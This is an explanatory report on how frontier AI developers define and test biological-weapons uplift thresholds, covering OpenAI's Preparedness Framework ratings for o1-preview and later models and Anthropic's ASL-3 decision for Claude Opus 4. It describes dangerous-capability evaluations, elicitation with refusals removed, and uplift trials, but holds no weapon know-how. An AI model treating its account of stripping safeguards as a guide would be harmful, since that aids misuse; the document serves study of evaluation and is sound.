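# Capability thresholds for biological weapons uplift in frontier AI and what a "high risk" rating means

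## What a biological capability threshold is

A biological capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model's developer says the model needs stronger safeguards because it could seriously help someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies publish these thresholds in their safety policies and test their leading models against them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate mitigation (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Twelve companies had published a safety policy by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them.

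A new model can be more helpful with biology than any model before it and still be rated "below High". High is OpenAI's name for the level at which a model can meaningfully help novices to create known biological or chemical threats. The rating depends on whether the model has reached that level, not on how much it has improved over earlier models. How reassuring a "below High" rating is depends on where the threshold is set and how well anyone can measure the model's distance from it.

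### Uplift and its baseline

The thresholds concern uplift, which is the increase in a person's ability to complete a task when they use the model, compared with a stated baseline without it. A model can contain a great deal of microbiology and give no uplift if the user could have found the same material in a library. Measured uplift therefore depends on which tools the person is assumed to have without the model, and companies have chosen different baselines. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, collects the wording in force in May 2025. OpenAI compared its models with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before today's chatbots existed. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon used the other research and tools that were public at the time.

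Comparing a new model with today's free models, a moving baseline, measures how much that release adds, while comparing it with the tools of a fixed year such as 2021 measures how far novices have come in total, including gains from other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that under a moving baseline, each new model may appear to add little as public tools improve, even while the absolute ability of models rises to a level that calls for a response. It also doubts that a fixed year will remain a suitable baseline, and it does not choose between the two.

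### Novices and known threats, experts and novel ones

In this literature, a novice is a person with basic technical training, such as a science degree, but no experience with the task. The exact definition varies between studies. An expert has advanced training in a relevant field, typically a doctorate. A known threat is a biological agent or weapon that already exists or that someone has made before. A novel threat is one that has not existed before and could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic.

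The Frontier Model Forum found that six companies' policies contained slight variations on the same core threshold, which is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. This was the only point on which the Forum found full agreement. Several companies add a higher threshold for experts and novel threats, which OpenAI calls Critical and Anthropic calls CB-2.

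Placing the novice threshold first makes sense because of who gains most from a model's help. Information about known threats already exists, and a novice's main difficulty is understanding it, applying it and recovering from mistakes. A language model can supply the specialised knowledge, troubleshooting help and step-by-step instruction that novices need. Many more people hold a science degree than have worked for years in the relevant specialty, so a model that closes this gap in expertise increases the number who could make a serious attempt. Experts gain less from the same help. For them, the greater worry is a new kind of weapon against which existing defences may be of little use, and helping to make one presumably takes a more capable model.

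Companies define their risk labels differently, so "High" may not mean the same level of capability at two companies. Microsoft's High level covers meaningful help to a person of medium skill (someone with a science education, for example) working on a known threat, or to an expert working on a novel one. Its Critical level includes a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person working on a known threat. OpenAI's novice, who has "a basic relevant technical background", resembles Microsoft's person of medium skill.

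The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the novice threshold mainly to decide on further risk assessment or safeguards. Reaching the threshold does not mean that an attack will succeed. The Forum points out that information alone may not get a person past practical obstacles, such as access to a laboratory.

### Kinds of threshold

A company could base its threshold on any of several measures. The crudest is the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Anyone with the training records can check this figure early, but it is a weak indicator of biological capability.

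A capability threshold describes something that a model can do, or can help a person do, that would matter in a threat scenario. For an outcome threshold, the developer first describes a scenario, such as a non-expert creating a biological weapon with a model's help, and then tests how much the model would contribute to it. In the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, a risk threshold is a numerical limit that the developer sets on the likelihood or severity of harm. The Forum judges that capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk thresholds and track risk better than computing power does. Outcome thresholds connect a model's abilities to actual harm, but their scenarios are hard to make both complete and realistic.

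In practice, one threshold can combine these kinds, as "able to help a novice create a known threat" describes both an ability and a scenario. The distinction still matters. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classifies OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold as a capability threshold and Google DeepMind's as an outcome threshold, because Google's wording requires additional expected harm at a severe scale. They argue that the same model could meet OpenAI's description of High without yet meeting Google's.

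Older industries use numerical risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure preventing continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A company that releases an AI model also accepts some risk, whether or not it states a figure. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

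Koessler and colleagues argue that stating the figure ties the decision to what society cares about and makes it harder for a company to decide how much risk is acceptable after learning how much its product poses. But estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a company that must stay under a number has a reason to produce low estimates. In 2024, they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to work out where the capability thresholds should lie, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. They expected companies to be able to rely more on risk thresholds if risk estimates improved.

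### Difference, ratio and an invented example

The arithmetic behind a risk threshold is simple. For one kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues write

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm a model adds is the value of this product with the model minus its value at the baseline. A model could raise any of the factors, for example by encouraging more people to try, but tests of uplift deal almost entirely with the chance of success. Evaluators can report a change in that chance as a difference (the chance with the model minus the chance without it) or as a ratio (the chance with the model divided by the chance without it).

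As an example with invented figures, suppose a novice without a model has a 1% chance of completing a demanding laboratory task. A developer has set its threshold at a 10% chance of success and releases three models in succession.

| | Chance of success | Difference from baseline | Ratio to baseline | Gain over previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | – | – | – |
| Model A | 2% | 1 point | 2 | 1 point |
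| Model B | 4% | 3 points | 4 | 2 points |
| Model C | 7% | 6 points | 7 | 3 points |

Each model improves on its predecessor by more than the last one did, but all three are below the threshold. The developer could truthfully say either that Model C makes a novice seven times as likely to succeed or that more than nine in ten novices would still fail. If the next model gained another four points, it would cross the threshold.

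Whether a model reaches the threshold depends on the measure as well as on the model. If the developer had set the threshold at double the baseline, Model A would already have reached it. The result also depends on the baseline, which can change. If Model B is free to everyone by the time Model C appears, C adds three points to what the public already has, a ratio of 1.75. C then looks less consequential than Model A did, although a novice using C is far more capable than one using A.

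The difference determines the added expected harm, because it is multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm from each success. Model C's six points add 0.006 successes a year if there is one attempt every ten years, and 0.6 if there are ten attempts a year. The ratio is often what researchers can estimate, since they test people on a safe substitute and may hope that the proportion carries over to the real task even though the absolute rate does not. But when the baseline is small, a small error in it can change the ratio a lot. If the true chance of success without a model were 0.5%, the ratio for Model C would rise from 7 to 14, while the difference would rise only from 6 points to 6.5.

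When a person must complete every step of a task, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If a novice without help has a 20% chance of planning the invented task properly and, given a sound plan, a 5% chance of carrying it out by hand, the overall chance is 1%. A model that raises the planning chance to 80% but doesn't help with the manual work brings the overall chance to 4%, which is the figure for Model B. On a test of planning alone, the same model would score near mastery. Anterola and colleagues argue more generally that large gains on informational steps may change the overall chance very little while the physical steps remain hard. They add that this reassurance is temporary, because laboratory automation and specialised biological software may lower the physical barriers too.

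Nobody can fill in every term of the equation for biology, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, no one has observed the rate of complete success, and the harm is a hypothetical count of casualties. In cybersecurity, Anterola and colleagues note, analysts can use incident records to correct a bad estimate. They set out to derive a common numerical floor for all companies but concluded that they could not yet give one for biology. In their assessment, there is no existing test that covers the whole task, leaves room for models to improve, and has been validated across the research community.

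### Showing that a model has crossed, and ruling it out

The percentages in the table are shown as exact, but in practice they would be estimates from a trial with a limited number of people. If seven of 100 novices succeed with Model C, the best estimate of the success rate is 7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%, which includes the line at 10%.

The developer can neither show that Model C has crossed the 10% line nor rule it out, because either conclusion would require the whole interval to lie on one side of 10%, and it runs from 3% to 14%. The trial also doesn't establish that Model C has a higher true success rate than Model B, whose 4% falls inside the interval. A trial of about 400 novices with the same success rate would be enough to bring the upper end just under 10%. Small trials leave much more uncertainty. For example, two successes in ten attempts, a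 result that Anterola and colleagues take from a cybersecurity test, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

A developer must choose whether to strengthen its safeguards only once a model is proven to have crossed a threshold, or whenever it cannot rule this out. Under the first approach, a company will sometimes release a dangerous model while it waits for better evidence, and under the second it will sometimes restrict a model that poses no such danger. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets European and Californian rules, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. So a High rating may mean that a model was shown to have crossed the threshold, or only that the developer could not rule it out.

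Many tests of biological knowledge can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has, because a model may have the knowledge without being able to apply it. OpenAI states that some of its evaluations have this limit. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, bases its procedure on this asymmetry. The developer identifies tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do, then tries to show that its own model robustly cannot do them. If that attempt fails, the developer applies the safeguards or halts development and deployment until it can apply them.

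Under the template, the developer also publishes two scores for its tests. The first is an early-warning score, below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached the threshold. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model at the threshold would score. A result between the two is equivalent to Model C's interval, and no single test will settle whether the model has reached the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to weigh several kinds of evidence together, but concedes that the field does not yet know which combination is enough.

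A model's failure at a task is evidence that it lacks the ability only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. This effort, called elicitation, is meant to bring out a model's full ability, including ability that its refusals would hide. METR's standard is the effort that a malicious person with complete access to the model might make. OpenAI treats the result of any one round as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because techniques for getting more out of a finished model keep improving.

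### Ability and the risk that remains

Because of this kind of elicitation, a High rating describes what the model could help a person do with no safeguards in place. It does not measure the danger from the public product, which may refuse dangerous requests, run under monitoring or reserve some functions for vetted customers. The risk that remains after such measures is usually called residual risk. OpenAI assesses it separately, considering the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and says that it does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels.

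A model rated above the line can add less risk than one rated below it. Suppose the developer in the example releases Model C, rated below the line, with no biological safeguards, so the full six points of uplift are available to anyone. Later it releases a model that would take a novice to 20%. It rates this model above the line and adds safeguards that withhold the help from nine in ten of the novices who seek it, which reduces the average gain to 1.9 points. If the number of attempts stays the same, the second model adds less risk than Model C.

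How a model is released matters for the same reason. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's added harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model the public can use through a company's servers. Restricting access lowers the factor below 1. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can raise it above 1, since anyone can then copy the model, train it further and remove its protections. They give no measured values of the factor for biology, and even their cybersecurity values are assumptions. The capability rating is still useful on its own because it indicates how much harm could result if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights.

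### Words in place of numbers

The biological thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected refer to a "significant", "meaningful" or "material" increase in ability, and none specifies a chance of success, such as 10%. The Forum acknowledges that no one has defined these words and that developers must therefore use their judgement. Two evaluators could look at the same data on Model C and disagree, one calling the sevenfold increase meaningful and the other finding the 93% failure rate reassuring. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a sensible test for a threshold: several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a given model has reached it. A threshold defined as a "meaningful" increase would probably fail this test.

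Stelling and colleagues measured this vagueness by scoring the twelve companies' policies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on the criterion of quantitative thresholds for signs of danger. No company stated the risk it would accept as both a severity and a probability of harm. OpenAI came as close as any by quantifying severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage), but it did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

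Those scores have limits, because the criteria describe an ideal taken from industries with decades of practice and the scoring involved judgement. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the policies promise, not what the companies do, so a company with good private procedures but a policy with little detail would score badly. A policy could also earn credit for a precise threshold set at the wrong level. Anthropic has since replaced the version they assessed. Harsh scoring is unlikely to explain the finding about numbers, though, because anyone can check the policies for them.

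It is less clear whether the companies could do better at present. OpenAI did give a figure for a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. It set that threshold at a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Past AI progress provides a record to measure against, but there is no comparable record for biological attacks. An invented figure, such as 10%, would be precise but uninformative. Experts at a meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favoured quantitative tiers where the modelling can support them and systematic qualitative modelling where it cannot. A qualitative threshold can still bind a developer if the developer specifies the test, the people, the baseline and the result that would count before the results come in.

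### "High risk" in law

The ratings are separate from the "high-risk AI systems" of the EU's AI Act, a category that depends on what a system is for, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Koessler and colleagues observe that the Act does not define its risk categories by the likelihood and severity of harm. Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice for developers of these models, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies that follow the Code must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do. Under the Code's fourth commitment, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they also undertake to specify their own criteria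 for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. California's SB 53, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, works mainly through disclosure. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework that includes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, but Anterola and colleagues read the law as penalising a developer only for departing from its own framework, and as setting no common threshold for all developers.

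## OpenAI's medium rating for o1 in 2024

OpenAI published its first thresholds on 18 December 2023, in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The policy sorted models into four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and raised its rating for chemical and biological weapons from Low to Medium. The company judged that o1-preview gave experts more help than earlier models had, but was still below High, the level that would have held up its release. An outsider soon checked that judgement using the testing details OpenAI had published.

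### The four levels of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The four levels for CBRN were roughly as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Little changes, because those resources already exist |
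| Medium | Meaningfully improve an expert's ability to create a known threat | Threats become more accessible, but experts already know a great deal |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or help anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough to create a threat | Many more people could make an attempt, and a weak novel threat may be an early sign of catastrophic ones |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, enable anyone at all to create a known one, or complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention | A novel agent of this kind could kill millions of people |

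For known threats, the Medium rating covers help to experts, and the High rating covers help to people with as little training as an introductory undergraduate course. A model could therefore become far more useful to experts without getting any closer to High, if novices also needed something it couldn't supply.

Each model received two ratings in each category, one before safeguards and one after. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or below. A model rated High before safeguards also needed tighter security against theft. OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, made a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decided, and the board could reverse the decision.

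Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, told Axios that "we really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). OpenAI described its risk levels from Medium up as "speculative". *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, welcomes the policy but says it is vague in several places and sets the Critical thresholds too high.

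### GPT-4o and the Low rating

OpenAI applied this scale to GPT-4o in August 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the report on testing that OpenAI published with the model, describes an experiment on biological threats similar in design to the company's earlier 100-person study of GPT-4. Experts and novices answered questions about the main stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned them to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse.

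The results appeared only as a chart. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by an employee of the foundation Open Philanthropy, the chart shows that novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help, while experts with the internet scored 30–50%. On that reading, novices with GPT-4o did better than experts without it.

OpenAI nevertheless scored GPT-4o as Low, because the model did not advance the ability to create biological threats enough to reach Medium. The rating is defensible, since Medium was about experts, and answering questions is very different from creating a weapon, but it required some judgement. OpenAI's 2023 framework illustrated a Low rating with a hypothetical test in which neither experts nor undergraduates wrote better plans with a model than with a search engine alone. The illustration was not binding, and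 OpenAI had left its figures blank. Still, if the essay's reading of the chart is correct, novices using GPT-4o improved a good deal.

GPT-4o's overall rating was already Medium, because a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category and GPT-4o had barely reached Medium for persuasion.

### Why o1-preview was Medium and not High

According to the essay's account of the o1-preview system card, OpenAI found that the new model, unlike GPT-4o, was significantly more useful than a Google search to trained experts planning how to reproduce a known threat. That met the definition of Medium. OpenAI did not rate the model higher because making such a weapon also takes practical laboratory skill, which its models could not replace. The full o1 model, which followed in December, received the same rating.

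Watching novices work in a laboratory with and without the model would have been the most direct test of the claim about laboratory skills. OpenAI was developing such tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released o1-preview before they were finished. In the meantime, it used three multiple-choice tests as early indicators.

ProtocolQA, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model can identify a deliberate error in an ordinary laboratory procedure. The questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, which OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, cover practical know-how that people outside the field would struggle to find. Cloning Scenarios, also from FutureHouse, tests whether a model can work out the outcome of multi-step DNA experiments from a description.

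| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57% | 74.5% (final version 81%) | About 79%, with internet search |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% | Not reported at the time |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% | About 60%, with specialist software |

All the o1-preview scores except the 81% come from a near-final version of the model. FutureHouse supplied the two expert figures. Only ProtocolQA shows a clear improvement over GPT-4o, so the move from Low to Medium was evidently based on the help o1-preview gave experts with planning. OpenAI used the three tests in the table to support its claim that the model was not High.

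### Whether the tests could rule out High

*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* sets two conditions for a test to rule out that a model could help a real novice in a laboratory. The test must be clearly easier than giving that help, and the model must clearly fail it. These conditions follow the same logic as METR's template policy.

ProtocolQA meets the first condition fairly well. Its questions are at the easier end of laboratory troubleshooting, particularly because they are multiple choice. But o1-preview did not fail it. The final version matched experts who had internet access, though OpenAI did not state this comparison in the card.

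The tacit-knowledge test looks harder, although outsiders could not be sure because OpenAI and Gryphon had not released sample questions. OpenAI gave no human score for it either, so readers could not tell whether 69.1% was a failure. The critic pointed out that well-known multiple-choice tests contain many faulty questions, and that 69% might already be as high as an expert could score.

o1-preview fell clearly short of experts only on Cloning Scenarios. The essay says the test had 41 questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 54% around the model's score of 39.4%, still below the experts' 60%. The first condition is the problem, because FutureHouse designed the test to see whether models could assist professional biologists with new research, and its questions can take an expert up to an hour. A model could fail them and still coach a beginner well in the laboratory.

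The critic also argued that o1-preview might have scored higher under better conditions, because the experts had specialist DNA software that the model lacked, and because a person working with a model can break a problem into pieces. The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker. When the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models such software, it found "no clear effect" on the cloning test. To show how much a human partner can add, the critic noted that GPT-4o alone scored around 0% on OpenAI's long-form biology questions, whereas novices using it had scored 50–70%, but acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking. Refusals could also explain the gap, since OpenAI later reported that models with safeguards scored 0% on parts of that test because they declined to answer.

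The essay concludes that the published tests could not show whether o1-preview was High, and that OpenAI may not have known either. This claim is narrower than saying the rating was wrong, and the scores support it. None of the three tests involved laboratory work, so the statement that models could not replace hands-on skill was based more on OpenAI's general understanding of biology than on its test results. The critic had a stake in the subject, since Open Philanthropy had funded both FutureHouse tests, but also praised OpenAI for publishing more than other companies did.

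OpenAI later began treating a threshold as crossed when it could not rule out that a model had crossed it. The medium rating for o1-preview would have been much harder to defend under that practice.

### Later evidence and the approach to High

OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the essay directly, but within a few months it published some of the missing comparisons. They appeared in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, which covers deep research, a tool for long investigations on the web that ran on an early version of OpenAI's next major model, o3. The card gives two human baselines for the tacit-knowledge test. A consensus of experts scored 80%, and an expert at the 80th percentile of those tested scored 63%. If the questions were the same as in 2024, o1-preview's 69.1% was better than most individual experts' scores but worse than the consensus score, and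 the critic's suspicion about this test was largely right.

By contrast, models scored below scientists on ProtocolQA when they had to write answers instead of choosing them. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions in this form and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42% and the consensus 54%, while the best model, deep research, scored 28%. Much of the earlier success on ProtocolQA may therefore have depended on having options to choose from, which supports OpenAI's view that o1-preview lacked something that laboratory workers have.

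BioLP-bench, another troubleshooting test with written answers, complicates this. According to the essay, GPT-4o scored 17% on it and o1-preview 36%, against an estimated 38% for experts. By February 2025, o3-mini and the models that followed it had outscored the experts. In a comment under the essay, the researcher who built BioLP-bench called the results of such tests highly inconsistent and concluded that "we might not measure things we think we measure". For example, an older Claude model and GPT-4o scored similarly on the original ProtocolQA, at 48% and 53%, but GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as the Claude model on BioLP-bench.

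Someone replied that o1-preview and the human experts had both scored about twice as high on ProtocolQA as on BioLP-bench, which would simply mean that BioLP-bench is harder. The researcher agreed that the o1-preview results were consistent but doubted that the two groups of experts were comparable, because he could afford only graduate students. A score above expert level can therefore mean different things on two tests that seem to measure the same skill.

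OpenAI rated deep research Medium, but described it very differently from o1-preview. It wrote that several of its biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and it expected the models to reach High in the near future. Deep research did only modestly better than o1 on some tests, such as a public multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, where it scored 90% to o1's 86%.

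Outside specialists from Signature Science, a consultancy, found the model meaningfully better than o1 at reasoning about novel threats. They looked at 31 scenarios and found none that reached High or Critical, because the model could not produce ideas that were both new and feasible. A separate group of outside experts, who had made only limited use of the model, concluded that it would not fully enable the average novice to create a biological threat. The 2023 definition of High was broader, since it referred to "anyone with basic training", which would include novices who are well above average.

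### What a Medium rating changed

The move to Medium changed little automatically, because the framework allowed OpenAI to release a Medium model on the same terms as a Low one. If OpenAI had rated o1-preview High before safeguards, it would have had to add protections and show that they lowered the rating to Medium before release. Those protections could have included removing dangerous material from the training data, making refusals more reliable or restricting access to trusted users.

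The critic was right that OpenAI had not committed to anything special at Medium, but the company did respond to Medium ratings. In the system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model also rated Medium for CBRN, OpenAI (2025) says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of its Medium ratings. The measures included filtering sensitive material from the training data, teaching models to reason about safety policies before they answer, and closer monitoring.

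The release did not depend on showing that these measures worked. The Safety Advisory Group gave o3-mini the same ratings with safeguards as without them, "to err on the side of caution", and the model was eligible for release either way. If the rating had been High, the release would have depended on the safeguards working.

### Version 2 and the end of Medium

OpenAI replaced the framework on 15 April 2025 with a second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work", which is close to what the critic had said about Medium.

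"Below High" now covers every degree of help short of the High threshold, so a model that is no better than a textbook gets the same result as one that greatly assists experts and almost enables novices. In February, OpenAI had rated deep research Medium and warned that its models were nearly at High. In April, it released o3 itself and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that the two models "do not reach the High threshold" in any category. Readers must now use the individual test results to work out how close a model is to High.

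OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The assistance is measured against what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The 2023 framework had instead used existing resources as the baseline, which changes over time. OpenAI uses its biological tests to assess both kinds of weapon, because biological threats could do more harm than chemical ones.

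A model is Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as an agent comparable to those in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control. It is also Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can make a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish with no person stepping in.

The new wording also changed the thresholds. In 2023, a model was rated High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat, even a weak one. In version 2, High covers only helping novices create known threats, and Critical covers only novel threats that are highly dangerous. A model that helped experts with weaker novel threats, but gave novices no meaningful help, could therefore fall below High. Critical also no longer includes enabling anyone at all to create a known threat.

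High and Critical both refer to a risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version had the same economic figure but referred only to "many individuals" without giving a number. High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, in this case terrorism with known agents, while Critical means that it creates an unprecedented new route.

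When a model reaches High, OpenAI must strengthen security during development and add safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use the model. OpenAI must judge that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, though it may adjust the requirement if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker protection. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had no Critical models, and later that year it designated ChatGPT agent as its first High model.

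OpenAI also stopped giving models a second rating with their safeguards on, a method it now called "flawed". For example, deep research with safeguards scored 0% on parts of the long-form biology test because it refused to answer, so the score is weak evidence of what a more persistent user might obtain. Version 2 instead requires a separate report on whether each safeguard works.

To decide whether a model has reached High, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an indicative threshold set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and any other evidence. It can conclude that the model has reached High, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can act without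 the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and may reverse them.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an academic critique, objects that this gives the chief executive sole control over who runs the evaluations, what resources they receive and whether they happen at all. The objection goes somewhat further than the text supports, since OpenAI states that every model covered by the policy undergoes the automated tests before release. But the concern about final authority is well founded, because the same leaders decide whether to release a model and whether to accept the group's finding that it is below High, and only the board committee can overrule them.

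## Claude Opus 4 and the threshold that could not be ruled out

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. It had not determined that Opus 4 needed them, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains that the company could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's published tests had left similar doubt about o1-preview in 2024, but OpenAI rated that model below its High threshold. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day as Opus 4, under the older ASL-2 protections.

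### The threshold and the rule for doubtful cases

The rules came from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had taken effect eight days earlier. ASL stands for AI Safety Level. In this policy, the term refers to a standard of safeguards, not to how dangerous a model is. A model needs ASL-3 when it reaches a threshold called CBRN-3, which means that it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". (Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its current thresholds are CB-1 and CB-2.)

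Anthropic adds in an appendix that its comparison with the 2023 baseline assumes attackers who have funding and up to a year but start without specialist expertise. The appendix refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so help with one stage might be enough, while the main text seems to require help with all of them. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is hard to make in practice and is unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, so outsiders know only part of the definition.

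The policy places the burden of proof on the claim that a model is below the threshold. To release a model under ASL-2 after a full assessment, Anthropic had to do four things:

- map the most likely and most serious threats;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not draw those skills out of a version without safety training;
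- forecast how much results might improve before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then apply ASL-3 and check that the model did not also need ASL-4, the standard for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme.

Once Anthropic had concluded that it could not rule out the threshold for Opus 4, its policy required it to apply ASL-3, or interim measures giving the same assurance, before release. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's announcement of the decision, understates this requirement by presenting ASL-3 as caution that the policy "allows". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of applying the policy, judged that the threshold could not be ruled out. They worked from a report by the company's testing team and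 a second internal team's critique of it.

### Three models and one threshold

Anthropic had already made this judgement about its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an archived copy of an earlier version, words the threshold identically, so the company was judging all three models against the same threshold. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* concludes that Sonnet 3.7 was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for ASL-2 to remain appropriate. But people using the model had done somewhat better on tasks that stood in for weapons work, and Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would require ASL-3.

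After that launch, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use. Anthropic therefore decided to protect Opus 4 partly before it had evidence about the model. It did base its decision about Sonnet 4 on the tests, judging that the model had improved too little to require ASL-3.

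### The weapons-planning trial

In the most direct comparison, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, gave participants up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed.

Each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic recruited through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main steps. Anthropic reported these results:

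| Group | Mean score | Difference from control | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – | – |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

The rounded scores give ratios of 2.52 (63 ÷ 25) for Opus 4 and 1.68 (42 ÷ 25) for Sonnet 4, so Anthropic presumably used unrounded figures. Sonnet 3.7, from the previous round of testing, had a ratio of 1.53.

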